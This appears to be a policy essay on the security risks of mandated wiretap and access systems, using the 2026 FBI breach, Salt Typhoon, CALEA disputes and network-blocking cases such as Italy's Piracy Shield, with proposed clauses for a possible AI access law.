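### The FBI breach of 2026

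A wiretap system includes the agency that receives and stores the data as well as the carrier. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its networks. Its notice to Congress, which the Associated Press obtained, described an unclassified system that held personal details of people under investigation and the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. These record which numbers a phone calls and which numbers call it, but not what anyone says. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the breach had exposed phone numbers.

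By early April the FBI had classed the breach as a "major incident" under federal information-security law, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The FBI confirmed this to The Hill and said the intruder had gained access through a third party. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026) identifies the system as the Digital Collection System Network and reports that the notice to Congress mentioned a commercial internet provider's infrastructure.

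IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* notes that the FBI and the Justice Department have not officially confirmed the system's name. Several outlets reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* cites a Fox News report that the breach was confined to FBI systems in the Virgin Islands, which would make it much smaller than the name of a national network suggests. The FBI began investigating on 17 February, so the intruder may have got in well before then.

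On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent intrusions into sensitive FBI and CIA networks, and that they had used an advanced AI hacking tool (Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026)). The report doesn't establish who was behind February's breach. But if such tools become common, many more people will be able to carry out attacks like the one in Athens, which required rare knowledge of Ericsson's software.

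The breach of the FBI's network matters here because a carrier could secure its own equipment perfectly and still have to deliver its customers' data to an agency that might lose it. CALEA did not create the hole in that network. It is unknown whether the intruder was looking for surveillance records or came across them, but the breach was more serious because the records were there.

### Why these systems attract intruders

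A wiretap function in a telephone exchange has to work on every customer, because nobody knows in advance whom a judge will allow the police to tap. An intruder who controls it can therefore tap any of them.

The wiretap function must also work without the suspect noticing, so illegal taps are as hard to notice as legal ones. In Athens, the phones of about 100 powerful people were tapped for months before undelivered text messages led to the discovery. Secrecy also reduces testing, because few outsiders can examine the equipment, and the people most motivated to look for flaws are criminals and spies, who won't report them. Landau, Blaze and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out that a company selling internet telephony doesn't rely on wiretap software for its normal business, so it has little commercial reason to pay to make that software very secure.

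Intercept systems also contain a list of targets, which can be more useful to a spy than the calls. Such lists existed before CALEA. In the 1980s the hacker Kevin Poulsen broke into the wiretap databases of the telephone company PacBell. Telephone companies then kept these databases at a few work centres in each city. Landau argues that CALEA led to more central storage, took people out of much of the process, and brought in outside companies to connect carriers with police agencies. Google also needed some record of surveillance targets to answer court orders. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers who broke into Google had reached a database containing years of information about US surveillance targets.

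In a hypothetical example, carriers keep 5,000 wiretap orders in 100 separate stores of 50 each, and each store has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in any year. On average, breaches would expose 100 orders a year. If the carriers moved all the orders into one store with the same risk, the average would still be 100, but each year there would be a 2 per cent chance of exposing all 5,000 at once.

A single store of surveillance orders could be safer than a hundred separate ones, because one place is easier to guard well. But attackers will also put more effort into breaching it, because it holds every order. A spy agency that stole all 5,000 orders could see which of its own agents are not under surveillance and can safely carry on. It couldn't learn this from one of the smaller stores, which would reveal only 50 of the people being watched.

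### Keys under doormats

In 2015 American and British leaders wanted companies to guarantee access to encrypted messages and devices. *Keys under doormats* is the best-known technical case against this. It had 15 authors, all computer scientists or security specialists, including Landau, Blaze and Schneier. Later comments by those three on Salt Typhoon therefore represent one school of thought, not three independent assessments.

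Abelson and colleagues first argue that mandated access would weaken encryption itself. Modern messaging systems use a new key for each exchange and then delete it, a practice called forward secrecy, so someone who steals a company's long-term key can't read old messages. If the police want to read old messages, somebody has to keep a way to recover the deleted keys, and anyone who steals it can read all those messages too. Many systems also use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it, so a third party who holds that key can forge messages as well as read them.

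They also object that mandated access would add complexity. Each new feature can interact with others unexpectedly, and access to encrypted data would require changes by hundreds of thousands of developers around the world. The access feature would also be hard to test thoroughly because the police would normally use it in secret.

Finally, somebody would have to guard the keys. Security engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several people so that no single thief can use them. Police demands for rapid access would make both precautions impractical. Abelson and colleagues point to the theft of federal employees' records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which showed that many agencies can suffer when they all depend on one insecure institution. Other governments would also want access, and a company would have to decide which of them to trust.

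These arguments are strongest against access to encrypted data, and weaker against CALEA. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that telecom carriers tend to use similar technologies and are more likely to have the resources to deal with new flaws. The paper describes the weaknesses that had emerged from telecom wiretap rules as "a small but troubling number of cases". Nine years later, Salt Typhoon gave considerably more cause for concern.

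### Blaze's proposals

On 2 April 2025 Blaze testified about Salt Typhoon before a House subcommittee. He argued that CALEA's requirements had hardly changed in 30 years while the networks had changed radically, and that breaking into a network was now much like any other computer intrusion. He called an attack like Salt Typhoon "inevitable" and expected it to happen again without significant changes.

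He called wiretaps an important tool for investigating crime and did not ask Congress to abolish them. In a passage quoted in Muffett's *Matt Blaze*, he proposes rigorous security testing of wiretap equipment, repeated over time and whenever carriers introduce new services or machines. He also wants the capability off by default and switched on only at facilities with active wiretaps.

Ongoing tests would address the failure Landau found at the FCC, and would probably catch flaws like those Cross and the NSA discovered. They would do less about weak passwords elsewhere in a carrier's network, which seem to have mattered more in Salt Typhoon.

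Turning the capability off would reduce the number of places an intruder could use it. American judges authorise so few criminal wiretaps that many facilities probably have none running at a given moment, although foreign-intelligence orders and pen registers would add to the total. But intruders may be able to turn the capability back on if it is disabled only in software. Vodafone Greece was not using its wiretap function, and intruders activated it with their own software. To stop them, Vodafone would have needed to leave the function out of its exchanges, or to make activation require a physical step that software could not perform. Either measure would delay lawful taps, but a short delay would seldom matter much because a judge's order usually lasts for weeks.

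### Can a well-run system be secure?

In a speech that Abelson and colleagues quote, former FBI director Comey argued that the police wanted a "front door, with clarity and transparency", not a back door. He asked companies to deal with security risks by planning for interception when they design a product, and warned that the alternative was a patchwork solution after investigators arrived with a court order.

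The incidents give this reply some support. Vodafone lacked the program for comparing taps with court orders, although the intruders' software hid its taps so well that it might have evaded that check too. The carriers that Salt Typhoon entered had left known flaws unfixed. Better management would have made both intrusions harder, with no need to abolish wiretaps.

Every carrier in the Salt Typhoon case already had a legal duty to prevent unauthorised interception, and the hackers still reached wiretap systems at several of them. Even if a well-run company could secure its system, a mandate also applies to badly run companies, and an attacker can pick the weakest. Anyone who defends mandated access on the grounds that companies can secure it should therefore also support testing and penalties strict enough to make them do so.

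The argument that police need wiretap access is harder to assess. Wiretaps lead to thousands of arrests a year, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm done by the stolen wiretap orders. In 1992 an FBI unit predicted that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible. Abelson and colleagues take the failure of that prediction as a sign that the FBI exaggerates, but Congress passed CALEA in 1994, and the law may be part of the reason the prediction failed. Opinions also differed within the government. Admiral James Winnefeld, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would rather have secure networks and a harder job for the NSA than vulnerable networks and an easy one.

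Telephone wiretaps are of proven use, and there are known ways to reduce their security risk, though carriers neglected most of them. Access to encrypted data would require companies to keep keys that they now deliberately avoid having. Better management can reduce the danger of keeping those keys but cannot remove it.

### When would an AI rule carry the same risk?

These incidents are a good guide to an AI access mandate only if the mandate shares several features with a wiretap system, most importantly a remote route into many customers' systems through one set of controls. For example, a law might require a cloud company to let officials inspect any customer's training run remotely. An intruder who stole an official's log-in could then copy the weights of several developers' models. This could be worse than a wiretap, which ends when the route is closed, because the intruder would still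 have the weights.

The access would also have to be secret by design. A customer who can see a record of every inspection may notice one that no official ordered. A rule under which inspectors visit a data centre by appointment and leave no equipment behind would create no permanent or hidden remote access.

A list of targets can create a risk even if it gives no access to anyone's systems. A central file of large training runs would interest a spy, and a file of developers under secret investigation would be even more attractive, because a developer who saw it would know whether to move or hide its work.

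If a law required a cloud company to keep a way to read data that confidential computing hardware now hides from it, the company would have to guard a secret it doesn't currently have, which is the problem described in *Keys under doormats*. By contrast, developers can publish information and report incidents, as California's SB 53 requires, without creating a technical route into their computers.

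Chatbot companies are in between. They already store many conversations, so a warrant for one user's account needs no new technical route, although the company will accumulate a list of the accounts investigators have asked about, as Google did. The risk would rise sharply if the law required a connection that let agencies collect conversations automatically, without an employee checking each request. Abelson and colleagues warned in 2015 that such a connection to a social network would be open to attack and abuse, even if it involved no encryption.

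## Who pays for mandated access, and who answers when it is breached?

When Congress passed CALEA in 1994, it authorised $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, which the Attorney General could use to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by 1 January 1995. If a carrier asked for reimbursement and the government did not agree to pay, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or made a major change to it.

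Carriers generally pay to make anything newer tappable. A carrier can ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable", and the FCC then weighs factors including the cost, the carrier's finances, privacy, public safety and the effect on telephone bills. If the FCC agrees, the government must either cover the extra cost or excuse the carrier. The police also reimburse a carrier's reasonable expenses for each tap, but in 2006 the FCC barred carriers from using those charges to recover the cost of making their networks tappable. A carrier can instead petition the FCC to adjust its rates so that customers cover this cost.

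The 1995 cut-off spared carriers from rebuilding old switches at their own expense and set a known upper limit on what Congress would have to pay. But the public contribution shrank each time a carrier replaced a switch. The police now get most of the wiretap capability without paying for it from their own budgets, so they have little reason to ask whether a cheaper or narrower one would be enough.

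### Immunity for carriers that help

Federal wiretap law bars lawsuits against a carrier for helping under a court order, or under an official's written certification that the law requires no warrant. If a carrier helps with an illegal interception and has neither document, a court can award each victim $10,000 or more without proof of financial loss. For a million customers, that would come to $10 billion. Carriers therefore have a strong reason to insist on one of these documents, but little reason to question a request that comes with one.

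In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*, alleging that the company had let the NSA copy vast amounts of internet traffic without warrants. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a secret room in a San Francisco exchange that received a copy of the traffic. In July Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, holding that no reasonable company could have thought the alleged programme legal.

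Congress changed the law while AT&T's appeal was pending. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 required courts to dismiss such a case if the Attorney General certified, with enough evidence, that the company had given no help or had a lawful basis for helping. The Attorney General could also certify that the company had helped with a counter-terrorism programme the president authorised between September 2001 and January 2007, and that the government had assured the company in writing that the programme was lawful. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of related suits in 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and no court ever decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

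Supporters of the immunity argued that a company shouldn't be liable for trusting the government's written assurances after a terrorist attack. This is reasonable, because a telephone company is badly placed to second-guess the president's lawyers about a secret programme. Supporters also argued that victims could sue the government instead, but that failed in practice. AT&T customers sued the NSA in *Jewel v. NSA* and lost after more than a decade without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal, largely because the evidence was a state secret. The 2008 immunity also weakened carriers' incentive to insist on paperwork when they receive a doubtful request, since they now know that Congress has protected companies before.

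### Does CALEA require carriers to secure their networks?

Section 105 of CALEA requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" starts only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of its own employees. Related provisions direct the FCC to make carriers supervise their staff, keep records of authorised and unauthorised interceptions, and submit their security policies to the agency.

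In January 2025, after Salt Typhoon, the FCC interpreted section 105 much more broadly. It reasoned that a carrier's duty to ensure that only authorised interceptions occur includes preventing all others, including those by foreign hackers. Carriers would be unlikely to do this without basic precautions such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication and prompt repair of known flaws. The FCC wanted these precautions across the whole company, because an intruder who enters through an office computer or a supplier can reach the wiretap system through the network. It also proposed rules requiring carriers and many other communications firms to adopt security plans.

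Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. It held that the earlier commission had ignored the words "within its switching premises" in the January ruling. It also reasoned that because several appeals courts define interception as capturing a communication while it is being sent, a duty to prevent interception does not cover stored records. It further objected that the earlier commission had announced obligations without making an enforceable rule. On policy grounds, it considered the January ruling too vague for carriers to know which flaws to fix first, and preferred the voluntary improvements carriers had agreed to make.

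Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that section 105 does impose a positive duty to secure the network and that the Communications Act lets the FCC implement it. She had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking to fix any vagueness or lack of consultation, but the majority declined. The majority had also listed security duties carriers already owed under securities and state law. Gomez replied that those duties had not corrected the weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited, and wrote that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers.

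The majority's reading fits the statute's wording better, but the January ruling better reflects how intruders operate, since at two Salt Typhoon victims they reached the wiretap system from elsewhere in the network. A narrower interpretation could have met most of the objections by requiring a carrier to secure every account and machine, wherever located, that can turn on an interception inside its switching premises. This would cover an administrator's log-in at head office but not a database of old call records. The FCC could still adopt this interpretation through an ordinary rulemaking, since even in its November order it accepted that it can make rules under section 105.

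### The GAO decision and the Senate bill

In January 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether the withdrawal was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before the rule takes effect, and gives Congress a limited period to reject it by a special procedure. The FCC replied that it had merely corrected an earlier order and restored the previous position.

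GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026), issued on 29 July, rejected that answer. An order normally settles a dispute between particular parties on particular facts. The withdrawal applied to every carrier covered by CALEA, changed what each had to do, and announced how the FCC would interpret the act. The withdrawal was therefore a rule, and the FCC had to submit it.

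The decision does not restore the January ruling, and GAO took no position on which interpretation of section 105 is correct. GAO's opinions don't bind the FCC, and the Congressional Review Act largely keeps disputes about compliance with it out of court. Congress could vote to reject the withdrawal, but the president could veto that. GAO's reasoning is also a problem for anyone who wants the January ruling back, because GAO found that the ruling too had the character of a rule, and the FCC had adopted it without public comment.

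Congress has meanwhile considered a voluntary approach. On 24 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to set up a working group of officials, carriers, suppliers and independent experts. The group would write best practices within 18 months and review them every two years or after a major incident, according to Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity in response*. Companies could choose to have an outside assessor certify that they follow the practices. The bill, the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let the industry members elect one of the group's two chairs. Warner had earlier criticised the FCC's withdrawal, arguing that voluntary codes without penalties would let Chinese hacking continue, so his bill seems to reflect what he thought could pass.

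Privacy advocates object to more than its being voluntary. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) on 13 November, argues that the bill would limit companies' liability and the states' power to act against them. EPIC had also defended the January ruling before the FCC. If a certificate protected companies from lawsuits, a weak standard would be worse for customers than none, because they would lose claims they have now.

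Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill on 18 November while Democrats boycotted the meeting, which also dealt with a disputed FCC nomination. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* that the boycott put the bill's future in doubt. Democrats take over the Senate majority in January, and any bill not passed by then lapses.

### Why carriers underinvest in security

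The police and the public gain from wiretap access when it helps solve crimes. Carriers gain almost nothing, yet they are usually best able to prevent a breach. Biden administration officials concluded that basic precautions would have made Salt Typhoon "far riskier, harder and costlier" for China, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Most of the harm from a breach falls on customers, the people they call, and intelligence agencies whose targets learn they are under surveillance.

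Suppose better security would cost a carrier $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A breach would cost the carrier $50 million in repairs and lost business, and would cost everyone else $500 million. The improvement would prevent an average of $22 million of harm a year, more than twice its cost. But it would save the carrier only $2 million a year, so a carrier that considers only its own costs won't make it. If the carrier had to compensate outsiders for half their losses, its expected saving would rise to $12 million a year and the improvement would pay for itself.

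These numbers are invented, and nobody can price a stolen list of counter-intelligence targets with much confidence, but the direction of the incentive is clear. In testimony to a House subcommittee, EPIC cited the federal cybersecurity strategy, in which the government acknowledges that market forces alone have not produced adequate security. A security standard with penalties could correct the incentive just as well as compensation could, but it would not help people whose data had already leaked.

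Police agencies also need an incentive to protect the data. They request the access and store what carriers deliver, and the 2026 breach of the FBI's network showed that data can be stolen from them too. The Privacy Act allows some claims against federal agencies, but a victim must prove both an intentional or wilful violation and a financial loss, which few people could do after spies stole records of their calls.

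### Does immunity leave victims without compensation?

Critics of mandated access sometimes argue that the state compels companies to create a danger and then protects them from the people it harms. This criticism fits *Hepting* fairly well. The customers lost their claim against AT&T because of the immunity, and the later case against the government also failed.

A carrier's legal immunity covers help it gives under lawful authority, but doesn't excuse leaving a default password on its wiretap server. Customers whose data hackers stole can sue for negligence, and state attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection law, as Washington's did in January 2025, accusing T-Mobile of inadequate security.

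Victims usually receive little. T-Mobile agreed in 2022 to pay $350 million over a theft of personal data affecting about 77 million people, which is less than $5 each before legal fees. That theft did not involve wiretaps, and it exposed Social Security numbers, which criminals can use for fraud. Someone whose call records went to a foreign intelligence service may have no financial loss to show. Many customers have also signed contracts that require private arbitration of disputes, and the person on the other end of the call may have no contract with the carrier.

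Fines do not fill this gap, because the money goes to the Treasury. The FCC ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay more than $100 million after third parties were able to access customers' location data, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). In June the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold the FCC's power to issue such orders. It also held that the orders are not conclusive and that carriers need not pay immediately, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reported. If a carrier refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue, and the carrier can then have a jury trial.

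Victims also have to learn of a breach before they can make a claim. The FCC expanded its breach-notice rules in 2023, and a divided appeals panel upheld them in August 2025. The Sixth Circuit vacated that decision on 31 July 2026 so that the full court could rehear the case (*Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026). In October, the judges heard arguments on whether the rules too closely resemble part of an earlier package that Congress had struck down (Neenan, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*, 2026). The FCC has been considering since September 2025 whether to reverse the rules (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says*, 2026). Wiretaps also make notice difficult, because telling a suspect that hackers had stolen the order to tap his phone would reveal the tap.

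So for breach victims the main obstacles are proof, secrecy and small awards. Repealing the immunity would remove none of them.

### Clauses for an AI access law

If a law required cloud companies or AI developers to build access for the state, the agency that wanted it should pay to build, test and maintain it from its own budget. A single payment with a cut-off date, as in CALEA, would work poorly for AI because data centres replace their chips every few years. If the legislature stopped the funding, the company should be free to remove the access route. Otherwise it would have to keep running a dangerous system with no money to secure it.

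The security clause should cover every account, machine and supplier through which someone could reach the access route, which would avoid the argument about "switching premises". A named regulator would need express power to set and update standards, and to penalize a first violation without the court order that CALEA requires. Independent testers should run the kind of repeated tests that Blaze proposed for wiretap equipment, and test the agency's end as well.

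Breach notice has to be quick, because a developer can't get stolen weights back. The law could require the company or agency that discovers a breach to tell the regulator and any affected developer within 24 hours, and affected users soon afterwards. A judge could delay notice to the subject of a secret investigation, but only until a fixed date.

A company that follows an apparently valid order should keep its immunity for doing so, but it should remain liable for poor security. The state should compensate people harmed by an unlawful order. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* explains that some American states already limit certain damages for firms that meet a recognised security standard, while leaving notice duties and government enforcement in place. An AI law could copy that safe harbour if it required companies to pass the independent tests to qualify.

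Victims would also need a fixed minimum payment without having to prove financial loss, and a public fund for breaches where nobody was careless. Stolen model weights could be worth billions of dollars, more than many cloud companies could pay, so the law would have to require insurance or make the state cover losses above a set amount. No clause can stop a later Congress from granting companies retroactive immunity, as Congress did for telecoms in 2008, but victims could still collect from the state if it had already promised to pay them itself.

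## Does blocking at the network level work?

A blocking order makes a carrier block chosen addresses, sites or kinds of traffic, which engineers call network filtering. Unlike wiretapping, which lets the police into the carrier's network, filtering requires no hidden access route and leaves no store of intercepted calls for a spy to steal. Governments have tried it against child abuse images, pirated football broadcasts, messaging apps and, more recently, chatbots, and neutrality rules generally make an exception for blocks that the law requires. Filtering can deter people who were only mildly interested in the blocked site, but it also tends to cut off lawful sites. The extent of this overblocking depends largely on the method.

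### How a carrier blocks a site

When someone opens a web page, the browser looks up the site's name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and gets back a numeric address. It then contacts the machine at that address, usually sending the site's name again without encryption, because one machine may host thousands of sites and uses the name to select the right one. After that, encryption normally hides the page itself. A carrier can block access at any of these points.

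| Method | How it works | Narrowest target | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-name blocking | The carrier's directory gives no answer, or a false address | One domain name | Customers can use another company's directory |
| Numeric-address blocking | The carrier drops all traffic to and from an address | One address | Many sites may share the address, and the target can move |
| Server-name blocking | The carrier reads the site's name as the connection opens, and cuts it off | One site on a shared machine | Newer encryption can hide the name |
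| Content inspection | Equipment examines the traffic itself | One page or file, if unencrypted | With encrypted traffic, the equipment has to guess from size, timing and pattern |

Encryption makes blocking coarser. A carrier that can't read individual pages has to block the whole site or nothing. Likewise, it can block a chatbot but not just the chatbot's answers about nerve agents. If encryption also hides the site's name, the carrier may have only the numeric address to go on. That address may belong to a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which serves thousands of customers' sites from the same machines, so blocking it could block other sites too.

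Encryption does not stop all blocking, however. *Encrypted DNS --> Privacy?* (2019) examined a censor who sees only encrypted directory lookups and blocks those that match the length of a banned name. This also blocks other sites with names of that length. Under two of the strategies in the study, the median site affected ranked below 500,000th in popularity, and the researchers thought a censor could accept that much damage.

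Address blocking can also be fairly precise if the list is good. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) measured how many domains shared each address on several security block lists, and found that the best lists caused only minimal collateral damage. But at least one of those lists covers machines that had recently launched attacks. A pirate who streams football through a commercial network is probably much more likely than those machines to share an address with a school or a shop.

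### What else gets blocked

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block their customers' access to child pornography. Providers could use three methods, including domain-name filtering, according to Quimbee's *Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert*. EFF's *Law "Blacked Out" More than a Million Legitimate Websites* explains that, to comply, they also had to block lawful sites that shared a domain name or IP address with a target.

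Federal judge Jan DuBois (2004) held the law unconstitutional in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* after a 13-day trial. In trying to block fewer than 400 sites, providers had also blocked more than a million lawful ones, while child pornography remained available online. The count of lawful sites comes from *Federal Court Strikes Down Pennsylvania Law*, a statement by the ACLU, one of the winning parties, but it reflects the court's findings. Many of those sites probably had few visitors, so the number may exaggerate the practical harm. Even if only one in a hundred mattered to anyone, the law would still have blocked about 25 lawful sites that mattered for each site it targeted.

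Russia knowingly did similar damage. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered carriers to block Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram kept moving its traffic to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept blocking them. Within days it had blocked more than 15 million addresses, and lawful businesses that used the same clouds became unreachable from Russia. Telegram remained mostly available, and government bodies kept posting there. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020, when the app's founder, Pavel Durov, put its Russian users at about 30 million.

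A state can sometimes block an app even when its developer tries to evade the block. A 2019 law put content-inspection equipment inside Russian carriers' networks, and in August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on both Telegram and WhatsApp. Better equipment didn't end overblocking, though. When Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter in March 2021, its equipment looked for "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com, whose names contain the same four characters.

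### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy's Law 93/2023 set up the fastest of these systems. Copyright holders enter the domain names and IP addresses of illegal streams into a platform called Piracy Shield, and carriers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the carriers nor AGCOM, the communications regulator, checks the request first.

AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocked sites, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy for *90th Minute* and checked it against two official and commercial lookup pages. Copyright holders made 3,782 blocking requests between February 2024 and June 2025, 80 per cent of them from Friday to Sunday, when most football is played. The requests covered 10,918 numeric addresses and more than 42,000 domain names.

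At the end of that period, 98.6 per cent of the addresses were still blocked, long after the matches were over. Illegal streamers often lease addresses temporarily, so the block can affect whoever leases the address next. Using a method designed to give a minimum count, Sommese and colleagues found hundreds of lawful sites affected.

In February 2024 the platform blocked a Cloudflare address and cut Italy off from more than 40,000 websites. On 19 October 2024 a copyright holder submitted for blocking a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services went down for several hours. Some users had trouble well into the next day because directories had stored the false answer. Domain-name blocking is usually more precise than address blocking, but it can also do a lot of damage when many people depend on one domain.

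The Italian parliament amended the law that October to allow blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word. The amendment also extended the blocking duty to directory services and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere. Owners of blocked sites gained the right to complain to AGCOM, which has up to five days to respond. An owner can therefore wait 240 times as long for an unblocking as a copyright holder waits for a block, and has to discover the block first. Since 2025, anyone can look up a single address on an AGCOM page, but this helps only people who already suspect a block.

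Cloudflare refused to join the Piracy Shield platform, and on 29 December 2025 AGCOM fined it about €14 million. In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell argue on Cloudflare's behalf that the law caps fines at 2 per cent of revenue in Italy, or about €140,000, and that AGCOM used worldwide revenue instead. They also cite a June 2025 letter in which the European Commission criticised the lack of oversight. AGCOM answers that a very large share of the illegal sites it blocks use Cloudflare's services, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*. Only one AGCOM commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine.

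The courts have mostly sided with AGCOM so far. In December 2025 an administrative court ordered AGCOM to show Cloudflare the records behind its blocking orders, but in the summer of 2026 the Lazio administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's whole case and upheld the fine (Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*). Cloudflare has announced a further appeal (Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*). Meanwhile, the number of domain names the platform had blocked rose from about 65,000 at the time of the fine to more than 121,000 by October 2026. By then it had also blocked over 20,000 IP addresses (Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026)).

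France's experience suggests that much of the collateral damage from blocking comes from doing it quickly and permanently. A French regulator verified the copyright holder's claim before providers blocked anything, and each block expired after a set time. Sommese and colleagues found few complaints of collateral damage and thought the time limit was the likely reason. France has since passed a bill that allows immediate blocking, so its record may get worse.

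Nobody has shown convincingly that Piracy Shield reduces piracy. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* described an early study that suggested some reduction. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reported that acts of piracy of all kinds fell by 8 per cent in 2024, to 295 million, while estimated losses from pirated live sport rose by 23 per cent, from €285 million to €350 million. These national totals don't isolate the effect of blocking from other changes that year.

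### One blocked site or fifty-three

Better evidence comes from Britain, where courts ordered the six biggest internet providers, with 98 per cent of the market, to block piracy sites in several waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three of those waves, using data from a company that pays people to let it record their web browsing on a PC.

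Everyone faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. If the blocks changed behaviour, the heavy users' habits should have changed most. The table gives the estimated change in visits for each extra monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites before the blocks.

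| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | 19 | 53 |
| Data | Ten groups of users | Ten groups of users | 24,620 individuals |
| Other piracy sites | File-sharing sites up 0.2% | File-storage sites down 1.4%, no fall at file-sharing sites | Down 1.2% |
| VPN sites | Up 1.1% | Up 4.5% | No clear change |
| Paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 1.3% | Up 1.0% |

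Blocking The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in Britain, cut visits to it by at least 80 per cent in almost every group of users. But its users went to other piracy sites and didn't start paying for films. When 53 sites were blocked at once, visits to them fell by 88 per cent, use of the remaining piracy sites also fell, and paid streaming rose. Someone who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month used paid services about 11 per cent more than they otherwise would have. For affected users overall, the increase in 2013 and 2014 was between 7 and 12 per cent.

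Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses dozens has to find an unfamiliar one, learn to use it and risk catching a virus, so a Netflix subscription may seem like less trouble. Other studies fit this explanation. When Dutch providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, the block had no lasting effect on piracy, while the shutdown of Megaupload, which stored the pirated files themselves, increased digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

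The study may overstate the effect of the blocks, because people picked out for unusually heavy piracy over three months will often do less of it in the next three anyway. The fall at unblocked sites began slightly before November 2014, and Danaher and colleagues concede that they probably overestimate it. Paid streaming showed no such earlier trend in 2014, so its rise is the more reliable result. Each study period also ended about three months after the blocks. In an earlier version, *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2018), Danaher, Smith and Telang disclosed that the film industry's trade association had given money to their research programme but had no editorial control.

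The heaviest users of the blocked sites cut back on piracy but did not stop. The 2014 panel included 122 people who had visited those sites at least 50 times a month. Their visits to all piracy sites fell from about 264 a month to 78, and their visits to paid sites rose from one to three. The film industry would be happy with that reduction, but a law meant to prevent all access would have failed.

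### The Italian ChatGPT ban

In spring 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data that OpenAI used to train the model behind ChatGPT. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI itself closed ChatGPT to users in Italy at the start of April, with no involvement from carriers. OpenAI restored the service in late April, after responding to the Garante with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

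Italy's ChatGPT ban cut off Italian programmers overnight while programmers elsewhere in Europe kept access, so economists could compare the two groups. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed a company or other organisation on their profile became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a new software release. The effect disappeared over the next three working days. Italians who listed no organisation showed no change.

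Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had spent those two days looking for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Italian interest in VPNs, measured by Google searches, was 52 percentage points higher than they would have expected. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9 per cent higher over the week.

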